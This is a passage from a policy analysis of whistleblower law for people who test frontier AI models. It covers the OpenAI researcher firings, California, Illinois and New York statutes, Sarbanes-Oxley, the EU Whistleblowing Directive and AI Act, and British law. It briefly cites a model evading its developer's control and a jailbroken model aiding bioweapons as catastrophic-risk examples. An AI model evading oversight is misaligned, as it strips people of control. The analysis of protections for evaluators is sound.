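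OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes. It told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings.

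The public evidence does not settle who is right. Leaking model designs would be a legitimate reason to fire someone, and the leak investigation gives OpenAI's account some support. But OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot check the charge. According to the thezvi blog, most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record, which is more a reason for suspicion than evidence about this case. Both sides could be partly right if Korbak used a channel OpenAI had not approved while doing a job it had given him.

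NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that the three feared in their letter that their dismissals "may be used to justify ending" the work with outside auditors. That work has not ended, as OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Korbak still sees the agreements' limited terms as a retreat, and wrote on X that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "just an awkward overpromise". There appear to be no reports that any of the three has sued.

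### Why staff who inform evaluators need protection

The three were employees, and the published accounts do not say that any of them went to a government office. Their case may still affect what staff are willing to tell evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is in a dispute with the company and is passing on what others told him. But the fear would make sense even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders and do not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

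Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lists the employees its assessors may speak to. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting the company to confirm what they learn informally. Anthropic instead told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture, so its engineers have to know which topics are forbidden rather than whether they may talk at all.

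Clear company rules would not protect an employee whose explanation to an evaluator ends up in a report to government. If only a few engineers understand a failed safeguard, and the developer has a list of who met the evaluator, it can probably work out who explained the failure. A law that protected only the evaluator would leave that engineer exposed. Protecting her only when she went to a regulator herself might not help either, because a conversation with an evaluator such as METR is neither an internal complaint nor a report to government. She may sensibly prefer to talk to the evaluator, who can test whether her worry is justified before anyone alerts an official. To protect her when she does, the law would have to cover what she tells the evaluator as well as what the evaluator tells the government.

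## Whom United States law protects now

As of early December 2026, no United States law clearly protects an external evaluator's employee against retaliation by a frontier developer. Some laws would protect her against retaliation by her own employer, which could matter a good deal if the developer complained and the evaluator fired her to save its relationship with the developer. Those laws would not stop the developer from ending the evaluator's access.

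Congress has passed no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork in which separate federal statutes protect workers in some industries, such as railways and food. Other workers rely on state statutes, or on state courts' rules against firing people for reasons that violate public policy. Those court-made rules are a weak basis for deciding to report, because even lawyers often can't predict how a court will apply them.

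The tester who found the attack on a water utility would need to know whether each law protects her against the developer, whether it covers a danger that breaks no law, and whom it lets her tell. Even insiders have trouble getting protection when they report dangers that break no law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that June. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

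### California's general whistleblower law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is probably the most important law for their staff. It forbids public and private employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. It protects reports to any government or law-enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most evaluators.

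California Labor Code section 1102.5 bans retaliation by an employer and anyone acting on the employer's behalf. A tester employed by a California nonprofit could not use it against a developer that ended the nonprofit's access, because the developer would be acting for itself. She could use it against the nonprofit if it fired her for reporting the developer's violation, since a state appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that the section also covers reports about third parties.

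She would still need to point to a law the developer broke, and building a model that can plan an attack on a water utility may not break one. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a developer whose own tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (getting round its safeguards), gives very effective help with making bioweapons. If the developer releases the model anyway, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government unless the developer also violated a law or regulation.

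New duties on developers reduce this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A tester who reasonably believed that a developer had published such a statement could report it as a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 would then protect her from retaliation by her own employer. This helps most when a developer misrepresents test results, and much less when it openly releases a system despite a warning.

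### SB 53 and its covered employees

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has its own whistleblower rules. They protect a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, notes that it is unclear which employees fit this description. He quotes a critic who says the law clearly excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors.

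The critic seems to be right. The definition describes work that evaluators do, but it covers only employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 as first introduced would have protected contractors as well as employees of frontier companies. A court would probably conclude that the legislature had considered contractors and left them out.

An evaluator could instead argue that she is legally the developer's employee. California law presumes that a paid worker is an employee of the business that hired her unless the business can show otherwise, so a self-employed tester hired directly by a developer has a plausible case. METR's staff at Anthropic have a much weaker case despite their employee-like access, because METR employs them and takes no payment from developers for its work.

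SB 53 does cover some dangers that break no law. A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. As Gantt explains, that means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways:

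- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The water-utility finding could fail this test even if the developer's own safety engineer reported it. Poisoning or interrupting a water supply might well injure more than 50 people. But if the model plans the attack and a human carries it out, the model has not acted without human oversight, and a cyberattack is not one of the listed weapons. The engineer would have a stronger case if the tests had shown the model carrying out the attack by itself.

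A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other state agencies are not on the list. The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, including evaluators, but a test result that has not led to harm or loss of control will often not count as an incident. Reporting to the office also does not make an outsider a covered employee.

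California has two new auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Certifying evaluators and registering auditors does not in itself protect anyone who reports a danger. Before relying on either law, an auditor's employee should check whether its final text expressly bans retaliation by developers.

### Illinois, New York and the risk of federal pre-emption

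The Illinois Whistleblower Act covers a much wider range of dangers than either California law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The activity need not be illegal, and she may report it to a government or law-enforcement agency.

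The words "of her employer" cause the difficulty for evaluators, because a tester in Chicago who reports a dangerous model is usually reporting the developer's activity, not her employer's. She might have better protection if she reported a failure in her employer's own testing. When Irregular's faulty test environment let models into real companies' systems, the dangerous activity was at least partly Irregular's own, so an employee in Illinois who reported a similar accident could have a claim against her employer.

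New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, is also limited to the employer's own activities, policies and practices. It covers both violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Unlike the Illinois Act, it expressly extends to individual independent contractors, so a self-employed red-teamer working for a developer in New York could bring a claim against that developer. An engineer employed by an evaluation firm would normally have a claim only against that firm. Section 740 allows reports to public bodies, but a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public.

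New York's new frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower clause, so section 740 remains the main protection there. Illinois also has a new frontier AI law, SB 315. Anyone planning to report under it should check the enacted text for a separate protection. If there is none, the general Act presumably applies.

Congress could displace some of these state laws. Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, says it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53's whistleblower rules could then disappear with the rest of that state law unless the federal law replaced them. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law.

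*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reporting that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill itself. That version would be less likely to override SB 53, but it might raise a new question about whether a state whistleblower rule is stricter than a federal law that has no such rule.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and *Lawson v. FMR LLC*

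Federal law already protects some people who work for a company's contractors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Section 806 of the act forbids a publicly traded company, or any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of that company, from retaliating against "an employee" who reports fraud. The section does not specify whether "an employee" means only the public company's own employees or also those of its contractors.

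The Supreme Court answered this question in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies under the Act but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Lawson said her employer drove her out after she questioned accounting methods she believed overstated the funds' expenses. Zang said his employer fired him after he raised concerns about errors in a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal appeals court threw out the claims because Lawson and Zang did not work for the funds themselves.

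The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion held that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. When a law bars a contractor from firing "an employee", she reasoned, the phrase ordinarily means the contractor's own employee. She also relied on the history of Enron, whose outside accountants and other contractors had retaliated against their own employees who tried to expose the fraud.

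Gitau and colleagues call the concern in *Lawson* (571 U.S. 429; their paper misprints the page number as 44) "directly analogous" to the evaluator problem. The case supports their argument in one respect, since it shows that Congress has protected people who see wrongdoing at a company that does not employ them. But Lawson and Zang sued their own employers, the contractors. Applied to AI, the ruling would stop a testing firm from firing its engineer at a developer's request. The Court did not decide whether a contractor's employee can also sue the public company. An evaluator's employee could argue that the ban on retaliation by public companies protects her as well. She would have to show that the developer had discriminated against her in the terms of her employment, and losing access to a model does not fit that requirement well.

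Section 806 is also limited to reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. A dangerous capability is not in itself any of these, but the section could apply if a developer told investors that its safeguards worked when test results showed that they did not, and the difference was important enough to matter to shareholders. The tester could then report the deception to a federal regulatory or law-enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a person with the right authority at her employer.

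The developer must also be a public company, roughly one that has registered securities or must file reports with the Commission. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta both qualify. The section would begin to apply to a privately held developer when it sold shares to the public. It is also unclear whether an unpaid evaluator works for a "contractor", because the Act does not define the word.

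The majority in *Lawson* did not set the limits of its ruling. The dissenters warned that it could cover a babysitter or gardener whose employer worked for a public company. The government had suggested protecting contractors' employees only when their reports concern the contractor's work for the public company. The majority saw no need to decide whether to adopt that limit, because the mutual-fund case fell well within any sensible one.

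Lower courts then began to set limits. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal district court in Pennsylvania rejected the claim of an employee who said his firm had overcharged its client, the drug company Merck. Merck, a public company, was the victim, and the court did not think Congress had meant to cover every fraud by a contractor. The case of an evaluator who reported that a publicly traded developer had deceived its shareholders would be much closer to the facts of *Lawson*.

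Congress has also had to correct narrow readings of section 806. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010. How many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed is unknown, but the episode is good evidence that an agency or court might not fill a gap in a definition merely because doing so seems to serve the law's purpose.

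### Evaluators with federal contracts or grants

Section 4712 of title 41 of the United States Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act for 2013 and extended it in 2016 to people who provide personal services to the government under contract. Section 4701 of title 10 has similar rules for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

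These statutes cover dangers even when no one has broken a law. An employee may report evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or of gross mismanagement or waste connected with a federal contract or grant. She may report it to a member or committee of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal official who oversees the contract, the Justice Department or another law-enforcement agency, a court or grand jury, or a responsible manager at the contractor. The list does not include an agency with expertise in AI unless that agency also oversees the contract.

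Whether an evaluator's staff benefit depends on federal money. If a federal agency paid a private laboratory to test frontier models, the laboratory's staff would have this protection against their employer. But an organisation does not become a federal subcontractor just because it tests models that the developer also sells to the government. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for instance, is a private arrangement. Even where section 4712 applies, the government orders the remedy against the contractor or grantee that carried out the reprisal. An evaluator's employee could even argue that the developer was responsible only under an unusual set of contracts, such as one that made her employer a subcontractor on the developer's federal project.

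A bipartisan bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (H.R. 5578; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would strengthen both statutes. It would protect the contractor or grantee itself as well as its employees. It would also cover former employees who reported before losing their jobs, and people who refuse an order to break a law related to the contract. Executive branch officials could not ask a contractor to retaliate, and no private agreement could waive the protections.

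The bill would set a useful precedent for evaluators by protecting the organisation, because a developer's most obvious form of retaliation harms the nonprofit rather than an individual employee. However, it would apply only to organisations with a federal contract or grant. House leaders listed it in July 2026 for a vote under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so anyone relying on it would need to check whether it has become law.

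Testers at CAISI, by contrast, are federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most of the federal civil service, protects them from government reprisals for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Only the government could dismiss them, but a developer unhappy with a tester's report could still withdraw from its voluntary agreement with CAISI.

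### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. The companion bill in the House is H.R. 3460. The Act would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. It would also protect reports of serious dangers that break no law, if someone had failed to respond to those dangers appropriately. Whistleblowers could report to a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or suitable people at their employer.

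As drafted, the bill would leave some external evaluators without a claim against the developer. It protects employees and independent contractors, but the U.S. Senate text defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for her work. A self-employed tester paid by a developer would therefore have a claim against that developer, while METR's staff would have one only against METR.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged Bill Cassidy, the labor committee's chairman, to back the bill. More than a year later, the bill had still not become law.

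In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legal 500 does not identify an objector. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but this bill may not have been one of them. Because a single objection is enough, we can infer very little from the failure about how many senators oppose the bill.

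There appears to have been no further action on the bill by early December. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be somewhat better in the new Congress. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, three of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to chair the committee where it has been pending. Senator John Hickenlooper has also named strong requirements for third-party evaluation as a priority. A bill with such requirements would be a natural place to protect the evaluators, though no leading Democrat quoted in the WFTV article has proposed this.

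### Protection by type of evaluator

Every evaluator in the table works for an outside organisation, except the independent researcher, who works alone and is not paid by the developer. "Own employer" means that the law would bar an evaluator's organisation from punishing her for a covered report, but would not stop the developer from ending the organisation's access. The table omits government testers and self-employed contractors.

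| Law | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Paid contractor | Unpaid partner | Embedded evaluator | Auditor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Own employer | Own employer | Own employer | Own employer | None |
| California SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks | None | None | None | None | None |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act and New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Own employer, for its own conduct | Own employer, for its own conduct | Own employer, for its own conduct | Own employer, for its own conduct | None |
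| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | No | Own employer, if the developer is a public company | Unclear | Unclear if unpaid | Own employer, if the developer is a public company | None |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Yes | Own employer, if it has a federal contract or grant | Own employer, if it has a federal contract or grant | Own employer, if it has a federal contract or grant | Own employer, if it has a federal contract or grant | None |
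| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Yes, after an inadequate response | Own employer | Own employer | Own employer | Own employer | None |

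## Whom European Union and British law protects now

European Union law protects external evaluators better than United States law does. It covers people who learn of a breach at a company that does not employ them, it can protect their organisation too, and it overrides confidentiality agreements. But it does not protect reports of dangers that involve no breach of law, and it probably gives little protection to a tester who works in California. British law does protect such reports, but it usually protects an evaluator's employee only against her own employer.

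### The Whistleblowing Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* requires every member state to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It applies to anyone in the private or public sector who learned of the breach in a work-related context. Under Article 4, this includes, at a minimum, employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, board members, and people who work under the direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The Directive also covers people whose work has ended and people who learn of a breach during pre-contract negotiations, which might help an evaluator who sees something alarming while still discussing access.

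The definition in Article 5 matters even more to evaluators because it covers breaches in the reporter's own organisation or "in another organisation with which the reporting person is or was in contact" through work. The Illinois and New York statutes lack the quoted words, so they leave out most of what an evaluator would want to report.

The Directive also protects organisations that the reporter works for. The retaliation it forbids includes causing loss of business and ending a contract for goods or services early. If a developer ended a nonprofit's access agreement because a tester had gone to the authorities, both the tester and the nonprofit could have a claim.

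A claim would be harder to bring against a developer that let the agreement lapse. Article 19 mentions non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts, although it forbids "any form of retaliation" and the definition of retaliation includes omissions. The rule on proof would help, because once a reporter shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the developer must prove that it had good grounds. However, the rule refers to a detriment "suffered by the reporting person", so a nonprofit suing over its own losses might not benefit from it.

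A breach means an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and within the Directive's scope. She may report internally first or go straight to the member state's designated authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel but need only open it to their own workers, so a developer could lawfully refuse to let an external evaluator use it.

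The Directive protects public disclosure in fewer situations. The reporter must have gone to the authorities without getting appropriate action in time, or must reasonably believe one of the following:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

A dangerous launch next week might meet the first condition. But Koivula and Koch, in a guide that explains the Directive to AI whistleblowers, warn that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often treating it as a last resort.

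Under Article 21, a person who reports under the Directive does not violate any restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This protection covers trade secrets, and Article 24 prevents any agreement from waiving it. A clause like OpenAI's, which forbids disclosure "to others", therefore could not make a protected report unlawful. The tester could give an authority the transcript of the water-utility attack, but her protection would be less certain if she also handed over details of the model's design that the authority did not need.

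These rules do not override laws on classified information or legal privilege, and they do not excuse someone who committed a separate crime to obtain the information they report. A private tester working with classified material could therefore have much less freedom to report than a colleague testing the same model without it.

The Directive binds member states, so an evaluator would normally rely on the national law that implements it. Koivula and Koch write that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. They also cite a 2024 report by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which found that several states needed to improve their laws' scope and measures against retaliation, so it is worth checking the national statute before relying on the Directive's wording.

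### How the AI Act comes under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to a November 2025 Commission statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, though a later amendment may have moved the date. Someone who reported earlier may still be protected if the same conduct broke a law the Directive already covered, such as one on product safety or data protection.

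Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An evaluator who believes a developer has ignored a serious test result can therefore often cite a legal duty that the developer may have breached.

### Unpaid partners, evaluators abroad and dangers that break no rule

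An unpaid evaluation partner has a good claim to protection. METR's staff, for instance, are METR's workers and learn about developers through their jobs. The Directive does not require the developer to pay or employ them. An unpaid individual could also qualify as a volunteer. Someone who tests a public chatbot at home as a hobby has a much weaker claim, because the Directive requires a work-related context in which the person could suffer retaliation.

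Evaluators outside the EU have a more serious problem. Koivula and Koch say that EU law must govern the professional relationship. Someone living in California would qualify with an EU employment contract but not with an ordinary Californian one. This test is harder to apply to evaluators because there are two contracts, one between the tester and her employer and another between her employer and the developer. It is unclear whether an access agreement under, say, Irish law would be enough if the tester's own contract were American, so relying on it would be risky.

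Most of the evaluators in the autumn agreements are American organisations, so this gap probably leaves much of their staff unprotected. Californian law would not fill it, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state or local law, not a breach of the AI Act alone. A tester could still have protection if the conduct also broke an American law.

The Directive does not protect reports of dangers that involve no breach of duty, even when the evaluator is in the EU. If the developer assessed the water-utility finding, added a safeguard it reasonably considered adequate, and documented its decision, the tester might still think the model too dangerous to release but would have trouble identifying a breach. She would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and turned out to be wrong. The Directive lets member states protect reports on other subjects, so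 a national law may be more generous.

Protection may also depend on timing, because Article 2(8) of the Act, in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The tester found the attack a week before launch, when the duties on marketed models might not yet apply. Her best argument is that the Directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", and that launching without proper mitigation would be one. This argument seems fairly strong if the developer has set an EU release date, but it is much weaker if the developer plans to use the model only internally. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether risks from internal deployment alone would qualify, and some embedded evaluators will spend much of their time on models used only internally.

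### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to the providers the Office supervises, a group that should include evaluators. Whistleblowers may write in any official EU language and attach documents.

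A person using the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow the report's progress. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies, so it is not fully independent, but it says it cannot verify these protections in practice. The AI Office has also committed to deadlines for replying.

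Anonymity may protect evaluators less than it protects employees of a large developer. For instance, only six people at Apollo have access under its pilot with OpenAI. If one of them sent the AI Office a transcript from that work, OpenAI could quickly narrow down the source once it learned what the transcript contained.

The tool also accepts reports that the law does not protect. The Commission has said that it welcomes information about possible breaches of the Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive does not protect every report of a serious danger, though an evaluator could take the Commission's statement to mean that it does. People outside the EU may use the tool too, but AIWI warns that the EU does not protect them against retaliation.

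For people the Directive covers, Article 6 gives reports to EU bodies the same protection as reports to national authorities. Koivula and Koch nonetheless expected national channels to offer the strongest protection, in a guide that seems to predate the tool, so a cautious reporter might want a lawyer's view before choosing between them.

The Commission's page on the tool gives no usage figures, and there appear to be no official figures elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether any external evaluator has used the tool, or how the AI Office treated any report from one.

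The AI Office also runs a separate complaints tool, which both organisations and individuals can use to complain about alleged infringements, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A nonprofit could complain in its own name, which might keep attention off a particular employee. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, so it suits evaluators willing to challenge a developer openly.

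### The Code of Practice's promise to evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains a promise written specifically for independent external evaluators. Under Measure 3.5, signatories will not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators:

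1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
2. do not deliberately break EU law by viewing, changing or using sensitive or confidential user data (if they do come across such data, they must take no more than they need, pass none of it on and erase it as soon as the law allows);
3. do not deliberately do anything with their access that seriously endangers the public;
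4. do not threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain with what they have found;
5. follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under the fourth condition, disclosure that follows policies and timelines agreed in advance does not count as a threat. Without such an agreement, an evaluator who tells a developer "fix this or we'll report it" takes a risk, even if she means it as a fair warning. Under the fifth condition, the developer's procedure cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk.

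The promise appears in the measure on monitoring models after they reach the market. The chapter's appendix on external tests before release contains no equivalent, so the promise probably does not cover the tester with the water-utility finding, who was testing an unreleased model. The promise mentions testing and publication but not confidential reports to government. The wording leaves unclear whether a signatory could punish an evaluator for telling an official something that she could safely publish, though that would be an odd result.

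The same chapter's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A commercial tester that earns a large share of its income from one developer may not qualify. An unpaid nonprofit has a better claim, though a developer could argue that free credits, devices and office space make it dependent.

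Measure 8.3 comes closer to protecting reports to government. It describes a developer not retaliating against a person who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks that she has reasonable grounds to believe. That would cover reports of a danger even when there is no breach. However, the Code lists this only as one example of a healthy risk culture, and the person must have learned the information through work "performed for the Signatory". An unpaid evaluator would have to argue that her work counts as performed for the developer.

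The Code also lets the AI Office learn of evaluators' findings without a whistleblower. Signatories must include available reports from their external evaluators in the Model Report, which they normally give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Existing confidentiality obligations still apply, and a finding left out of the evaluator's report would not reach the AI Office this way.

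Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the 21 companies on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Meta's chief global affairs officer said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has not made the Code's promise to evaluators.

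The promise is hard to enforce because the chapter gives an evaluator no procedure for claiming damages or regaining her access. The Commission can enforce the Act itself, and a signatory that broke the promise would find it harder to rely on the Code as evidence of compliance. The evaluator could complain to the AI Office, but it is uncertain whether retaliation that breaks Measure 3.5 also breaches the Act. The promise is probably more useful as a public standard to cite against a developer than as a legal remedy.

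### British public interest disclosure law

Britain's protection comes from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. These rules protect "workers", whom section 230 of the 1996 Act defines as employees and people who agree to do work personally for another party that is not their client or customer. An engineer at a British evaluation company is that company's worker, so section 47B protects her from her employer, and from colleagues and agents acting for it, but not from a developer that ends the company's access.

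Section 43K widens the definition of "worker" to cover some people supplied by a third party, such as agency staff. The business where they work can count as their employer if it largely determines the terms of their engagement. An embedded evaluator could argue that the developer is her employer if it chose her hours, tasks and equipment. She would also have to show that she worked for the developer, which is difficult when her job is to assess it independently.

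British law is less restrictive about what a report can contain. Under section 43B, a worker may disclose information if she reasonably believes that it shows someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" and that disclosing it is in the public interest. This applies even if nobody has broken a law. The danger can also arise abroad, so a report about an American developer could qualify. The tester would still have to explain why the model's ability to plan an attack makes danger to people likely, not just possible.

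How much an evaluator must show depends on whom she tells. She can tell her employer, or the developer if she reasonably believes the problem relates to its conduct. She can also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that ministers have listed for particular subjects, but she must then reasonably believe that the subject falls within the body's remit and that her information is substantially true. This is a stricter test than the one for telling her employer.

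The UK AISI does not appear to be a prescribed person under the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014. It is part of a government department and does not regulate AI developers. The Order lists the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive, but each covers only its own subjects, which do not obviously include a model's hacking ability. Ministers amend the list, so a tester should check the current version before she reports.

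The UK AISI may be one of the legally riskier places for a tester to send her finding, although it is the British office best able to understand it. Her report could still qualify under the rules for wider disclosures, but she would have to meet further conditions, such as reasonably fearing that her employer would punish her or that someone would conceal the evidence. Fewer conditions apply if the problem is exceptionally serious, but a tribunal would still ask whether the disclosure was reasonable.

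British law is also weaker on confidentiality. Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer that would stop her making a protected disclosure. It does not cover an access agreement between a developer and an evaluation company, or a confidentiality promise that the tester signs directly with the developer. She might argue that the public interest justified the disclosure, but that defence is less certain than the Directive's explicit protection from liability.

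The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects of protected disclosures from April 2026, which does not help evaluators who report dangerous models. Members of both Houses of Parliament have also proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, but none of those proposals had become law by the end of 2025, and it is uncertain how far any wider reform has advanced in 2026.

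## Deciding who is protected and which reports count

A law to protect external evaluators would have to cover people the developer does not employ, protect reports of dangers even when no one has broken a rule, and specify how sure an evaluator must be before reporting. Senator Grassley's pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a sensible starting point because AIWI and CARMA have published amendments that would extend it to evaluators.

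### The gap between two definitions

The U.S. Senate text defines "covered individual" to include current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as anyone engaged in commerce "who pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. The ban on retaliation applies only to employers.

The tester with the water-utility finding is a covered individual, but only the nonprofit is her employer. A court might read the word "includes" as allowing it to add to the list of covered individuals, but that would not help her, because the definition of employer would still depend on who pays. The nonprofit has no claim either, even if the developer pays it a fee, because an organisation is not an individual.

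The definitions also affect whom she can safely tell. The bill protects a report to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, if that person works for her employer. Evaluators normally take a worrying result to the developer first. If the tester told only the developer's head of safety, and the nonprofit fired her for upsetting its partner, she would probably have no claim under the bill.

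Other proposals in Congress have the same gap. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower rules. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these proposals would protect only people whom a company pays, which leaves out unpaid red-teamers and academics.

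### The AIWI and CARMA amendments

Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson* and section 4712 as precedents for protecting people who work one contract away from the company they report on. They propose four changes to the bill:

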